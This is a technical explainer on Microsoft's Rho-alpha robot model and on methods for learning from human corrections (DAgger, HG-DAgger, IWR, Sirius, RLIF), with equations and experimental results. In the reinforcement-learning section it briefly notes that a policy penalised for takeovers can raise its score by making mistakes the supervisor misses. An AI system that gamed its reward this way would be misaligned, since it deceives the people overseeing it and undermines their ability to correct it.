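# Rho-alpha and robots that learn from human corrections during operation

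## What Microsoft announced in January 2026

Rho-alpha is a robot control model that Microsoft Research announced on 21 January 2026. It uses camera images and touch sensors to turn instructions in ordinary language into movements of a two-armed robot. Microsoft also aims for the model to learn from people's corrections of the robot's mistakes while the robot stays in service. Roboticists have studied such learning since at least 2011. It has become more pressing with large general-purpose robot models because their success rates on unfamiliar tasks and in new surroundings remain low, as Bagaria, Chen and colleagues noted in *Rho* (2026), a later Microsoft report. A robot that keeps learning also creates a problem for whoever is responsible for it, because a check made before delivery covers only its behaviour at that time.

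A video in *Advancing AI for the physical world* (2026), Microsoft Research's announcement, shows a situation where learning from corrections would help. Two UR5e arms, made by the Danish company Universal Robots and fitted with touch sensors, are instructed to pick up a power plug and insert it into the bottom socket of a surge protector. The right arm has difficulty inserting the plug, and a person then guides the arm in real time.

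### The terms, from the plug to the correction

Before the person steps in, a policy controls the arms. A policy is a program that takes in what the robot senses and outputs its next action. Rho-alpha is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy built on a model of images and text that takes camera views and an instruction and outputs robot actions. Developers start from a model of images and text because recordings of robots at work are scarce and captioned pictures are plentiful. A network trained on captioned pictures already links the words "bottom socket" to a region of an image, so the robot data only has to teach it to link that region to motor commands.

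A smaller part of the VLA, the action expert, produces those commands. It outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, often about a second long, which the robot then carries out. Chunks help limit compounding errors. When an arm is slightly off course, the policy gets a camera view slightly unlike its training data, so the next action is slightly worse. Chunks reduce the number of separate decisions, and so the chances for this to happen, which is one reason Bagaria and colleagues give for using them. However, an arm working through a chunk does not respond to anything new unless the controller stops early and computes another chunk.

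Developers train VLAs mainly on demonstrations. In a demonstration, a person performs a complete task by teleoperation, meaning direct control of a robot through a device, while a computer records the camera images, the positions of the arms and the commands. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output, until it produces similar commands in similar situations. A 3D mouse, such as the well-known SpaceMouse, is one of the simpler devices for teleoperation. It sits on a desk and has a knob that the operator pushes and twists in six directions to move the robot's gripper.

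In the plug video, the person takes over when the task is half done. A takeover, which many papers call an intervention, is the moment a person takes control from a running policy. The actions the person then supplies are called corrections once they are recorded as training data. *FlowDAgger* (Murray, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the July paper that set out Microsoft's correction method, represents each correction as a pair $(s, a^*)$, where $s$ is what the robot sensed and $a^*$ is what the person did in response.

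A correction and a demonstration can look alike in a data file, but they come from different situations. Someone who demonstrates plug insertion well will rarely get the plug stuck at an angle on the rim of the socket, so a hundred good demonstrations may contain almost no examples of how to free it. When the policy gets the plug stuck this way, a person can take over and free it, and the recording becomes an example of how to recover.

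A robot does not necessarily learn from a takeover. Unless someone stores the person's actions and trains the policy on them, it will have the same trouble with the same socket next time. The caption to the plug video describes help but does not mention learning. Microsoft also did not specify whether the person used a 3D mouse in that episode, or whether the guidance replaced the policy's commands entirely or was added to them. The video is evidence that a person could assist Rho-alpha in the middle of a task, but Microsoft did not say in the announcement whether the model was any better at plugs afterwards.

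### How an action expert makes a movement

Microsoft did not disclose in January how Rho-alpha's action expert computes its chunks. Most recent VLAs use flow matching or a closely related method, as do the models Microsoft released later in the year. Much of the later work on corrections depends on this mechanism.

The difficulty that flow matching addresses is that a task usually has several good solutions. Suppose that in half of the demonstrations the gripper passes to the left of a cable and in the other half to the right. A network trained to output a single best guess will tend towards the average of the two, straight into the cable. Flow matching avoids this by starting from a random vector, the noise input (papers also call it the latent), and moving it step by step until it has become an action chunk. Different noise inputs can end in different movements, some to the left and some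 to the right, each of them sensible. Each step follows the same rule:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \frac{1}{K}\, v(x_k, t_k, s)$$

Here $x_0$ is the noise input, $K$ is the number of steps (about ten in robot policies, according to Murray and colleagues) and $x_K$ is the finished action chunk. The symbol $s$ stands for the information the policy acts on, which consists of the camera views, the state of the arms and the instruction. The fraction of steps completed is $t_k = k/K$. The function $v$ is the neural network, which outputs a velocity, meaning the direction and speed at which the vector should move next.

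For example, if the noise input is a single number, −0.5, and the network outputs a velocity of 2.0 at every step, each of the ten steps adds 0.2. The result is 1.5, which might represent a movement of 1.5 millimetres. A real chunk contains one such number for every controlled quantity of both arms at every moment it covers, which easily adds up to several hundred numbers.

To train the network, developers take a chunk from a recorded demonstration and a random vector, blend the two in some random proportion, and have the network predict the difference between them, which is the direction leading from noise to chunk. They repeat this over the whole dataset and penalise the squared error. (Bagaria and colleagues run the clock the other way, with noise at time 1 and the action at time 0. The procedure is the same.)

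After training, the only randomness is in the noise input the policy starts from, so the same observation and noise always produce the same chunk. Engineers can therefore change what the robot does in two ways. They can fine-tune the model, which means changing its weights by training it further on data for a new task or robot. Or they can leave the weights unchanged and choose the noise input instead of drawing it at random. FlowDAgger, the method of July 2026, takes the second approach with frozen models, whose weights stay unchanged while something attached to them is trained.

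### What Rho-alpha is

Microsoft built Rho-alpha from Phi, its series of comparatively small vision-language models, and described it as the first robotics model from that series. Rho-alpha is designed for bimanual manipulation, which means handling objects with two arms. Andrey Kolobov, a principal research manager at Microsoft Research, told TechTalks that a second gripper makes folding laundry, packaging food and assembly work faster and more robust (*Microsoft's new Rho-alpha model brings tactile sensing to robotics*).

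Microsoft calls the design "VLA+". The plus refers to additional senses and additional ways of learning. In January the additional sense was touch, and Microsoft was still working on force sensing.

Camera images and the instruction go through the large vision-language part of the model, which identifies what is in the scene and what the words refer to. Touch readings from the fingertips skip that part and go directly into the action expert, which combines them with the processed images and text and with the robot's joint positions. Kolobov told TechTalks that physical senses are there to make the model more reactive, and that the action expert is only a small fraction of the whole network. Because it is small, running it often takes less compute than running a large network as often.

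At the time of the interview, running the action expert, or part of it, on touch at a much higher rate than on images was a long-term goal. Until a policy does that, if a plug catches on the rim of a socket, the arm can respond only when the next chunk of actions is due. Microsoft did not publish the length of Rho-alpha's chunks or how often the model computes a new one, so outsiders could not estimate the delay. TechTalks's conclusion that the robot can react to resistance instantly goes further than what Kolobov described.

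Almost nobody has recorded touch data in quantity, which also shaped the choice of training data. Microsoft trained Rho-alpha on a combination of demonstrations on physical robots, taken from commercial and open datasets; simulated tasks; and a very large set of questions and answers about images from the web. To create the simulated data, it used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a score, inside Isaac Sim, a robot simulator from the chip maker Nvidia. The resulting policies generate recordings of completed tasks without a person at the controls. Abhishek Gupta of the University of Washington, who worked with Microsoft on this, said the reason was that teleoperation is impractical or impossible in many settings.

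Simulated contact always differs somewhat from real contact, and policies that do well in a simulator often do worse on a real robot. Kolobov said Rho-alpha does not need simulated contact to match real contact closely. The simulated data only has to provide "a rough prior idea of what tactile and force feedback looks like", which physical recordings can then refine. This approach is reasonable, but it should be tested by training the same model with and without the simulated touch data, and Microsoft showed no such comparison. The open Rho models of September 2026 do not provide this evidence either, since their makers list touch under future work.

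Rho-alpha supported a fairly narrow range of hardware. Microsoft Research was evaluating it on two-armed set-ups and humanoid robots. But TechTalks reported that the model supports only manipulation, so it cannot steer a mobile base or move a humanoid's body. Most of its training data came from two-finger grippers. Customers whose robots use suction cups or many-fingered hands would have to collect more data and train the model further.

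Organisations had to apply to a Research Early Access Program to use Rho-alpha, and Microsoft promised to release it later through Foundry, its platform for AI models. In the longer term, Microsoft planned to let robot manufacturers, integrators and users train and "continuously adapt" their own models on their own data, hosted in its cloud. Learning from corrections is an important part of that offer, because a general-purpose robot is less useful to a factory that has to wait for an engineering team whenever a socket moves.

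### Two versions of the learning claim

Microsoft's pages disagree on whether Rho-alpha could already learn from corrections. Microsoft Research described this ability as work in progress. It wrote that it was "working toward enabling" the model to improve continually during deployment through feedback from people. Further down the page, it wrote that the team was "focused on tooling and model adaptation techniques" that would let the model learn from corrective feedback.

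Microsoft's *Rho-Alpha*, a second page on the company's Azure labs site, repeats most of the same sentences word for word, but the two about learning differ. In this version, "our work enables" the model to improve continually during deployment, and Rho-alpha "can continue learning from this kind of corrective feedback online". Because so much of the text is identical, someone almost certainly edited one version into the other, changing a goal into an ability or the reverse.

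By June 2026 the labs site had a newer version of Microsoft's *Rho-Alpha* with even stronger claims. In it, Microsoft says the model "learns continually" from teleoperation and adapts to new environments and tasks "without an explicit retraining cycle", and contrasts it with systems that "ship frozen".

The available dates don't settle which of the January wordings came first. According to Microsoft's record for the research page, it was published at noon GMT on 21 January and last changed on 26 January. The 26 January change did not introduce the careful sentence, because eWeek's *Microsoft Debuts Rho-alpha Robotics Model for Next Phase of ‘Physical AI’* (2026), published on 22 January, already contains it nearly verbatim. The Azure page is undated, and the earliest dated copy in a search index is from 1 February.

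The stronger version may be older than that copy. On the day of the launch, The Robot Report's *Microsoft Research reveals Rho-alpha vision-language-action model for robots* (2026) said the company claimed that Rho-alpha "can continually improve with feedback provided by people", and added that corrective feedback can help the model "continue learning". The phrase "continue learning" is in the Azure text but not on the current research page. The newsletter Turing Post, writing the same morning, also credited the model with online learning from corrections after deployment. It is unclear from the surviving copies whether both versions were in circulation from the first day or two reporters each shortened "working toward" into the stronger claim.

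Most of the coverage that followed used the stronger wording. Robotics & Automation News (2026) described the model as "designed to improve over time during deployment". TechRadar's *Microsoft unveils first robotics model targeted at boosting physical AI* presented operators' corrections as feedback the system can learn from, but cautioned that the value of the new sensing was still being evaluated. Electronics For You's *teaching robots to handle change* stated flatly that "the system learns from these corrections" and placed the robots in homes as well as laboratories. The Korean outlet DigitalToday reported that Ashley Llorens, the Microsoft vice president quoted in the announcement, said the team had designed the model to keep improving in the field. The corresponding sentence on the English research page uses the phrase "working toward".

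The careful version deserves more weight because it comes from the research group's own announcement, while the stronger one came with no method, number or demonstration to support it. Microsoft may well have had promising internal experiments in January, but readers of the announcement had no way to tell.

### Forgetting, and when to update

TechTalks, rather than Kolobov, stated that Rho-alpha keeps learning after deployment. In the interview, Kolobov warned that as the model learns from feedback on one task, "its performance on tasks not being exercised at the moment may degrade" unless developers take care to prevent it.

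This is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills when a model is trained on new data. It can happen because a VLA uses largely the same weights for different tasks, such as the plug and toolbox tasks. If a team fine-tunes the model on fifty corrections from the plug task and nothing else, each training step adjusts the weights to reduce the error on plugs. Those adjustments may spoil the movement that closes a toolbox lid, but the training data contains no toolbox examples that would reveal the damage. The team finds out only when someone next asks the robot to do the toolbox task. Murray and colleagues, including Kolobov, later cited this loss of broader skills as one reason to leave a model's weights unchanged.

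In January, the remedy for forgetting in Rho-alpha was more conventional. The system can collect data and update the model at regular intervals, which in effect reminds it of past experience. This is TechTalks' paraphrase, not a quotation from Kolobov, so it is weak evidence of how the system works. Collecting data for a week before updating does not by itself prevent forgetting, because fifty plug corrections do the same damage on Friday as on Monday. Mixing examples of the old tasks into the training data helps, because a spoiled toolbox movement then shows up as an error and the training corrects it. Updating at intervals gives an opportunity to do this, but somebody must have kept the old data, or at least a representative part of it. A customer who received only the finished model may not have that data.

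The interval between updates also affects testing. Each batch update produces a checkpoint, a saved and fixed version of the model. Engineers can test a checkpoint on the plug task, the toolbox task and the robot's other tasks before loading it onto a working machine, and they can return to the previous one if the results are worse. If the weights instead change after every correction, the robot may be running a version that nobody has tested. "Learning during deployment" covers both arrangements and several in between.

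Regular updates on collected data are hard to reconcile with the later Azure text's promise of adaptation "without an explicit retraining cycle". Collecting data, training on it and loading the result is a retraining cycle in the ordinary sense, even if software runs it overnight without an engineer. The Azure text may refer to a different technique, perhaps one that attaches a small trainable part to a frozen model. That would preserve what the main model had learned, but it would not guarantee the robot's old behaviour, because the attached part also affects what the robot does and can be wrong on tasks outside its training.

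### What Microsoft left out

The January 2026 announcement did not include an algorithm for learning from corrections. To reproduce the idea, an engineer would have needed to know which weights change, what the training penalises, how many corrections an update requires and whether training also uses old data. Microsoft Research promised a technical description "in the coming months".

The announcement did not include success rates either. The page has nine clips with instructions. Three show the plug and the toolbox, and in the other six the robot works on BusyBox, a test device with buttons, sliders, switches, wires and a knob. To Microsoft's credit, the clips run at real speed, while sped-up footage is common in the field. But a clip of the robot pulling out the red wire does not show how often it succeeds, and Microsoft did not report how many attempts it had filmed. BusyBox would have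 been well suited to measuring success rates, since its six modules can be swapped and turned to produce many layouts of the same controls. In February, *Benchmarking Affordance Generalization with BusyBox* (2026) reported such tests by the device's designers and found that new layouts were hard even for strong models. The abstract names π0.5, from Physical Intelligence, and Nvidia's GR00T-N1.6.

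The most important omission, given the claim, was a test of learning before and after corrections. A straightforward test would place the plug and the surge protector in a fixed set of starting positions and count how often the policy succeeds without help. An operator would then correct it over some number of attempts, the model would train on those corrections, and testers would count again from the same positions. Repeating the count on the toolbox would show whether the model had forgotten earlier skills. Training a second copy of the model on an equal number of ordinary demonstrations would show whether corrections help more than additional data alone.

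Microsoft's researchers published FlowDAgger, a method for learning from corrections, in July 2026 and tried it on models from other developers. Their robot tests of such learning on a Microsoft model came in September, with the release of Rho.

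## Learning from takeovers, 2011 to 2023

The name FlowDAgger combines flow matching with DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, an algorithm for learning from an expert's corrections. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) and presented it at a conference in 2011. Over the next twelve years, roboticists developed it into a procedure in which a person watches a working robot and takes over when something goes wrong, producing the robot's next training data. They tested it on small, single-task policies. Developers now start from large VLAs, so those success rates are mainly of historical interest, but the roboticists' rules for collecting and weighting corrections are still in use, including in FlowDAgger.

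### Why copying demonstrations fails

Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to learn from demonstrations, trains a policy to copy the expert's recorded actions. A robot's actions affect what it senses next, so small errors compound, but behavioural cloning treats each action as independent, as if the robot were labelling separate photographs. The underlying problem is covariate shift, the mismatch between the states in the training data and the states a policy reaches by itself.

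Ross and colleagues showed the effect in two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a person steered a kart around a track floating in space, and a simple program learned to steer from the screen image. Training on more of the person's laps did not make the program fall off less often, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a good distance. The policy that copied it often got stuck against obstacles because it had no examples of getting clear, the same problem a robot has when a plug sticks on the rim of a socket.

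### How errors add up

Suppose a task has $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, with 1 for a step that goes completely wrong. $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost when the policy $\pi$ does the task, and $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits. For behavioural cloning, Ross and Bagnell had shown in 2010 that

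$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Until the policy first disagrees with the expert, it is in states the expert also visits, where its average error rate is $\varepsilon$. Over $T$ steps, the chance that it departs from the expert's path is therefore at most $T\varepsilon$. After that, its training doesn't guarantee good behaviour, and it may fail at every remaining step, of which there are at most $T$. Multiplying the two gives a bound of $T^2\varepsilon$.

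With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 50$, the chance of a departure is up to 0.5 and a departure adds up to 50 to the loss, so the extra loss can reach 25. A policy that agrees with the expert 99% of the time can therefore incur half of the maximum loss. This happens if the policy makes all its errors at the first step and never recovers from them. An average error rate of 1% over 50 steps then means a wrong first action in half of the runs, so the average loss is exactly 25.

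For a policy that has learned to act well in the states it reaches by itself, Ross and colleagues proved a different bound:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the states the policy itself visits, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes every later step. The proof starts with a run in which the expert does everything, then gives the policy the first step, the first two, and so on until the policy does the whole task. Each step handed over raises the expected cost by at most $u$ times the probability that the policy and expert disagree at that step. Over all $T$ steps, these increases add up to at most $uT\varepsilon$.

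In the same example, the extra cost is at most $0.5u$. If the expert needs three steps to correct a mistake, $u$ is 3 and the extra cost is at most 1.5, compared with 25 for behavioural cloning. But if the robot drops a glass on the floor in its first movement, no expert can rescue the task, so $u$ can be as large as 50 and the bound is 25 again. The advantage depends on the expert being able to correct mistakes, which is usually possible with a badly placed plug.

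Using 0.01 in both formulas slightly favors DAgger, because a policy's own states are more varied than the expert's, which makes a 1% error rate harder to reach on them. The full guarantee also adds a constant and requires a number of training rounds roughly proportional to $uT$. It assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point, which was true for the simple controllers in the games but generally isn't for neural networks. Later theory, such as *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), has revisited how the error depends on the length of the task. Still, the factor of $T^2$ helps explain why action chunks are appealing, since they lower $T$, although they also make each decision harder to get right.

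### The DAgger loop

DAgger produces training data from the states the policy itself visits. Its simplest version works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy learns to copy the recorded actions.
2. The policy performs the task by itself, while a computer records every state it reaches.
3. The expert goes through those states and supplies the action they would have taken in each.
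4. The new pairs of states and actions join all the earlier ones, and a new policy trains on the whole collection.
5. The loop returns to step 2. At the end, the developers keep the policy that does best in validation.

Because the dataset keeps all the earlier data, a policy that has learned to recover from the edge of the track still trains on driving down the middle. Optionally, in step 2, the expert's action replaces the policy's with a probability that shrinks each round. This substitution keeps a poor early policy from filling the dataset with states that a better one would never reach.

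In the racing game, each round was one lap, or about 1,000 images. After five rounds the kart almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which mixed several policies at random, the kart still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

Labelling is feasible when the action is one steering value for each image, but it is much harder for a robot arm. In *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) calculated that a 30-second task with 20 commands per second would give a person 600 states to label after every run. For each state, the person would have to estimate the right movement and rotation of the gripper without seeing the result.

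*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that people also control machines badly when the machine does not respond to them. A driver cannot judge how far to turn a wheel that has no effect. If control switches between the driver and the policy, the steering seems to lag, and the driver may overcorrect. In both cases, a half-trained policy is controlling a real vehicle at least part of the time.

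### Letting the person decide when to act

Kelly and colleagues solved this by giving the person complete control for as long as they wanted it. In HG-DAgger, short for Human-Gated DAgger, the policy runs until the person judges that it has left the safe region. The person then takes over, brings the system back and returns control. The executed action is

$$a = g\,a^* + (1-g)\,a_{\text{policy}}$$

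where $a^*$ is the person's action, and $g$ is 1 while the person has control and 0 otherwise. Only data with $g = 1$ goes into the training set. DAgger's labels thus become corrections, which the person supplies while driving normally.

In the test, a car had to weave between stationary cars placed about 30 metres apart on a two-lane road. The policy received a few measurements, such as its speed and the distance to the next obstacle in each lane. Behavioural cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger all started from the same policy, trained on 10,000 of the expert's actions, and added about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the policy had control most of the time. Kelly and colleagues suspected that the apparent lag was spoiling the driver's labels.

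The researchers also tested the policies on a real car with simulated obstacles. In five obstacle layouts, the policy from behavioural cloning had one collision and left the road six times. DAgger's had one collision and left the road once, while HG-DAgger's did neither. The researchers considered this too little data for a statistically significant result. They also acknowledged that HG-DAgger does not suit tasks where danger develops faster than a person can notice and react.

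The timing of takeovers was also informative. The policy was a group of neural networks, and Kelly and colleagues measured its uncertainty by how much the networks' outputs differed. They recorded this uncertainty at every takeover and set a threshold by averaging the last quarter of the values. In simulation, runs that started above the threshold had about 12 times as many collisions per metre as runs that started below it. Later researchers used similar measures to build robots that ask for help.

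### How much a correction should count

HG-DAgger discards everything the policy does by itself. Mandlekar and colleagues argued that this is a mistake for robot arms. A policy that retrains without examples of its own successful behaviour may change a great deal, and then fail in new places for which nobody has recorded a correction. But if all the data counts equally, the few corrections have little influence. Their method, Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), keeps both kinds of data and draws half of every training batch from each. The policy $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, minimises

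$$\lVert \pi_\theta(s_I) - a_I \rVert^2 + \lVert \pi_\theta(s_R) - a_R \rVert^2$$

where $(s_I, a_I)$ comes from the corrections and $(s_R, a_R)$ from the rest. With 1,000 correction samples and 9,000 others, each correction sample counts nine times as much as any other. The rule suits tasks with what the researchers call bottlenecks, short phases that allow almost no error, such as putting a coffee pod into its holder. People tend to take over just before a bottleneck and return control just after it, so the corrections show both where it is and how to get through.

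All the experiments took place in simulation because pandemic restrictions kept the team away from its robot arms. Operators watched a video stream in a web browser, held down a button on a smartphone to take over, and moved the phone to move the arm. In one task the arm had to thread a rod through a ring, and in the other it had to load a coffee machine and close the lid. Each operator began with 30 demonstrations and then did three rounds of corrections, each about a third the size of the original dataset. For comparison, the operators also recorded an equal amount of extra full demonstrations.

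| Training data and method | Threading, one operator | Coffee machine, three operators |
|---|---|---|
| Initial demonstrations only | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| Additional full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| IWR without equal shares | 74.7% | – |
| IWR | 87.3% | 87.5% |

Microsoft's January 2026 announcement lacked this comparison with ordinary demonstrations. On the threading task, corrections were no better than the same amount of additional demonstrations until the training gave them more weight. The weighting itself seems to be responsible, since IWR reached 87.3% on threading and 85.6% on coffee when Mandlekar and colleagues applied it to the data that operators had collected with HG-DAgger. The absolute figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of many checkpoints for every method. The coffee results also varied by about ten percentage points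 between runs.

The team also tested whether frequent updates matter by having one operator collect all the corrections in a single round, with no retraining in between. This made no significant difference on the threading task and lowered success on the coffee task by about 7 percentage points. Repeated rounds probably help more on longer tasks because each new policy reveals mistakes the previous one never got far enough to make.

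The equal-share rule remained in use after these small networks. In 2026, Murray and colleagues used it for FlowDAgger, which draws half of each batch from corrections and half from runs the policy completed successfully without help.

### Corrections during deployment

*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) made collecting corrections part of the robot's regular work, whereas in HG-DAgger and IWR it had been a phase of training. In the paper's system, Sirius, the robot does its job while a person watches and takes over when necessary, so the tasks still get done. Meanwhile, a computer trains the next policy on all the data collected so far. When a round ends, the new policy goes onto the robot and the cycle repeats. This is close to the learning Microsoft described for Rho-alpha, although Sirius updates in batches and each policy handles only one task.

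Sirius divides the data into four classes: demonstrations, corrections, the robot's ordinary actions, and its actions just before a takeover. A person needs time to notice a problem, about two seconds for the operator in this study, so the last 15 or so actions before a takeover are probably the ones that caused it. IWR would train the policy to repeat them. Sirius gives each sample of class $c$ the weight

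$$w(c) = \frac{P^*(c)}{P(c)}$$

where $P(c)$ is the share of the class in the data and $P^*(c)$ is the share it should have in training. Corrections get a training share of one half, and actions just before a takeover get zero. Demonstrations keep their natural share, and the robot's ordinary actions make up the rest. Suppose a dataset consists of 20% demonstrations, 10% corrections, 5% actions before takeovers and 65% ordinary robot actions. The weights are then 1 for demonstrations, 5 for corrections, 0 for actions before takeovers and about 0.46 for ordinary actions. From 2023, researchers went further and used takeovers as a negative reward in reinforcement learning.

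Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated tasks and two with a real arm, which had to fit gears onto shafts and pack coffee pods into a drawer. The policies worked from camera images. Training started with 30 to 80 demonstrations, followed by three rounds of deployment in which the person took over with a SpaceMouse. Without help, the trained policy had a success rate 8% higher than the best earlier methods in simulation and 27% higher on the real arm. The real-arm figures rest on one training run per method and 32 trials. Success was highest when corrections made up half of the training mix.

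Storage is a practical problem for a robot that collects data continuously. In the simulated tasks, Liu and colleagues limited the memory to 500 runs, out of more than 3,000 for one task and more than 1,600 for the other. They compared five rules for choosing which runs to delete. Only one rule, deleting the runs with the fewest takeovers, worked as well as keeping everything, and training then converged twice as fast. So a company may not need to keep all its old data to keep improving a policy at one task. The experiment does not show whether such a small memory would protect a general-purpose model from forgetting other tasks.

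The share of time the person spent in control fell from round to round. This measures only part of the person's effort, because they still had to watch the robot constantly. Each task also had only one operator, and someone more cautious or less skilled might have taken over at different moments and produced different training data.

### What the control device changes

Corrections also depend on the device a person uses to take over. A 3D mouse makes taking over easy because pushing its knob sets the gripper's speed. An untouched knob therefore commands no movement, and the person can start from whatever pose the robot is in. In Sirius, the operator returned control when they stopped moving the SpaceMouse.

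The drawback is that the operator controls only the gripper while software works out the joint angles, so the operator can easily overlook an elbow that is about to hit something. *GELLO* (Wu, Shentu and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a small 3D-printed replica of the robot's arm with the same joints. When the operator bends the replica, the robot takes on the same joint angles. Twelve people without professional training in teleoperation used three devices to control a pair of UR5 arms in five tasks, including plugging in a USB cable. They succeeded in 92% of attempts with the replicas, 72% with virtual-reality (VR) controllers and 63% with 3D mice. The robot collided with itself five times with the 3D mice and once with the replicas. The participants had only five minutes to practise with each device, so the results may not hold for experienced operators. A 3D mouse cost about $150 and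 a replica about $300, while using a second UR5 as the controller would have cost about $30,000.

More recent comparisons suggest that the best device depends on the movement. In *Static Is Not Enough*, Zhou, Hou and Baraka (2026) had 25 people use a VR controller and a SpaceMouse, a type of 3D mouse. Success rates did not differ significantly on two slow tasks. On a fast one, flipping an object in a pan, people succeeded in 31% of attempts with the VR controller and never with the SpaceMouse, which smooths out sudden movements. They also found the SpaceMouse more demanding. Everyone used it second, so they may have been tired by then, though they also had more practice. In *A User Study on the Suitability of Teleoperation Interfaces*, by Aoki and Itadera (2026), 23 participants pushed more buttons with a VR controller but turned more knobs with a 3D mouse, and found turning them less tiring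 with the mouse. A small, steady twist of a 3D mouse keeps the gripper turning, while someone twisting a VR controller soon reaches the limit of their wrist.

In all these studies, people did whole tasks, but a takeover begins in the middle of one. If a replica arm is lying on the table when the operator takes over, its joint angles will not match the robot's, and the robot will jerk towards the replica's pose. *RoboCopilot* (2025) describes a system that avoids this with a motorised arm, known as a leader arm. It mirrors the robot's pose while the policy is in control, so it is already in the right position when the operator takes hold of it.

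The motors also let the person feel what the robot touches. In the simplest form of such a device, each motor applies a torque

$$\tau = k\,(q_{\text{robot}} - q_{\text{leader}})$$

where the two $q$ are the angles of the same joint on the robot and on the leader arm, and $k$ sets the stiffness. Before the takeover, this torque pulls the leader arm along with the robot. Afterwards the robot follows the leader arm instead. If the plug catches on the rim of the socket, the robot's joint falls behind, the difference grows and the person feels resistance. An ordinary 3D mouse gives no such signal, so its user has to notice the jam on camera or by looking at the robot. The GELLO replicas don't provide force feedback either, because their inexpensive motors are too weak.

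*RoboCopilot* criticises 3D mice as a means of taking over and includes tests on real robots, but it does not directly compare its system with a 3D mouse. It therefore does not measure how much better a policy learns from corrections that a person could feel.

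## Reinforcement learning from interventions, 2023 to 2025

DAgger and its successors train a policy to copy what a person did. If an operator frees a jammed plug slowly and clumsily, the policy learns to do the same. Teleoperation makes this worse, because few people are as precise with a 3D mouse as with their own hands. Copying can also teach the wrong lesson. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake at the last moment instead of learning to avoid such situations.

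From 2023, researchers addressed this limit with reinforcement learning. A person still watches the robot and takes over, but training adjusts the policy to raise a score rather than to imitate the person's actions. The policy can therefore become faster or more reliable than the person who corrects it. However, somebody has to define the score, and training may raise it in unwanted ways. For example, if takeovers lower the score, a policy can raise it either by working better or by making mistakes that the supervisor does not notice.

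### Rewards, values and advantages

A reward $r_t$ is a number that the training program assigns to each step of a task. The return is the sum of the rewards from the current step onwards, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Suppose the only reward is 1 for completing the task, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. A robot that finishes after 50 steps has a return of about 0.61 at the start, and one that finishes after 80 steps has about 0.45. Training for a higher return therefore makes the robot faster, even though the reward itself does not depend on speed.

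The value function $V(s)$ is the return to expect from situation $s$ if the policy carries on as usual. $Q(s,a)$ is the return to expect if the robot first takes action $a$ and then follows the policy. The difference between them is the advantage:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

If a plug is touching the rim of the socket, $V$ might be 0.6. Pushing harder might have a $Q$ of 0.3 and backing off to realign the plug a $Q$ of 0.8, so their advantages are −0.3 and +0.2. An imitation method learns to realign the plug only if a person demonstrates it. With reinforcement learning, the robot can also discover this on its own if it sometimes tries it.

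In practice, neural networks estimate these quantities from recorded attempts. An on-policy algorithm evaluates the policy that produced the recordings, while an off-policy algorithm can evaluate a policy using actions from another source, such as an older version of the policy or a person with a 3D mouse. Off-policy algorithms are therefore a natural choice for learning from corrections.

### RLIF: a takeover as a penalty

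RLIF, short for Reinforcement Learning via Intervention Feedback, needs no description of the task. Its reward depends only on whether the person steps in:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the person takes over at the next step} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The method relies on the fact that people can often tell when a robot is going wrong, even if they could not do the task well themselves. The penalty applies to a single step, but training also lowers the estimated $Q$ of the earlier actions that led there. A car trained this way can learn to avoid the actions that lead toward a collision as well as the last one before it. An existing off-policy algorithm, RLPD, trains the policy on everything in the recordings, including the person's actions, without requiring the policy to copy them.

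Luo and colleagues also derived a bound on how far the resulting policy falls short of the best possible one:

$$V^* - V^{\text{RLIF}} \le \min\left(V^* - V^{\text{ref}},\; V^* - V^{\text{exp}}\right) + \frac{\delta\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $V^*$ is the value of the best possible policy, $V^{\text{exp}}$ is the value of acting as the person does, and $V^{\text{ref}}$ is the value of the policy the person has in mind when judging the robot. $\delta$ is the size of mistake the person lets pass, and $\varepsilon$ measures how often the learned policy departs from the person's own actions and from the policy they have in mind. The bound for DAgger has $V^* - V^{\text{exp}}$ in place of the minimum, so a person who judges well but steers badly limits DAgger more than RLIF. Both are upper bounds, so they do not prove that RLIF always does better.

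In simulation, the supervisors were programs of known skill. When the task was to rotate a pen with a robot hand and the supervisor succeeded in only about 10% of its own attempts, RLIF reached 64%, HG-DAgger 29% and DAgger 9%. In another task, a two-legged robot had to walk, and a score of 100 represented a very good expert. With a supervisor that scored about 20, RLIF scored 103 and HG-DAgger 12. RLIF had no advantage with the best supervisor. One version of HG-DAgger, in which the supervisor had control 85% of the time, scored 113, compared with 109 for RLIF.

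The researchers then tried RLIF on a real robot arm with a human operator, who took over by touching a 3D mouse. Training started with five deliberately mediocre demonstrations. After six rounds of practice, which took 20 minutes including resets and computation, the arm fitted a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres in all 20 test trials. After seven rounds, it unfolded a cloth in 95% of trials.

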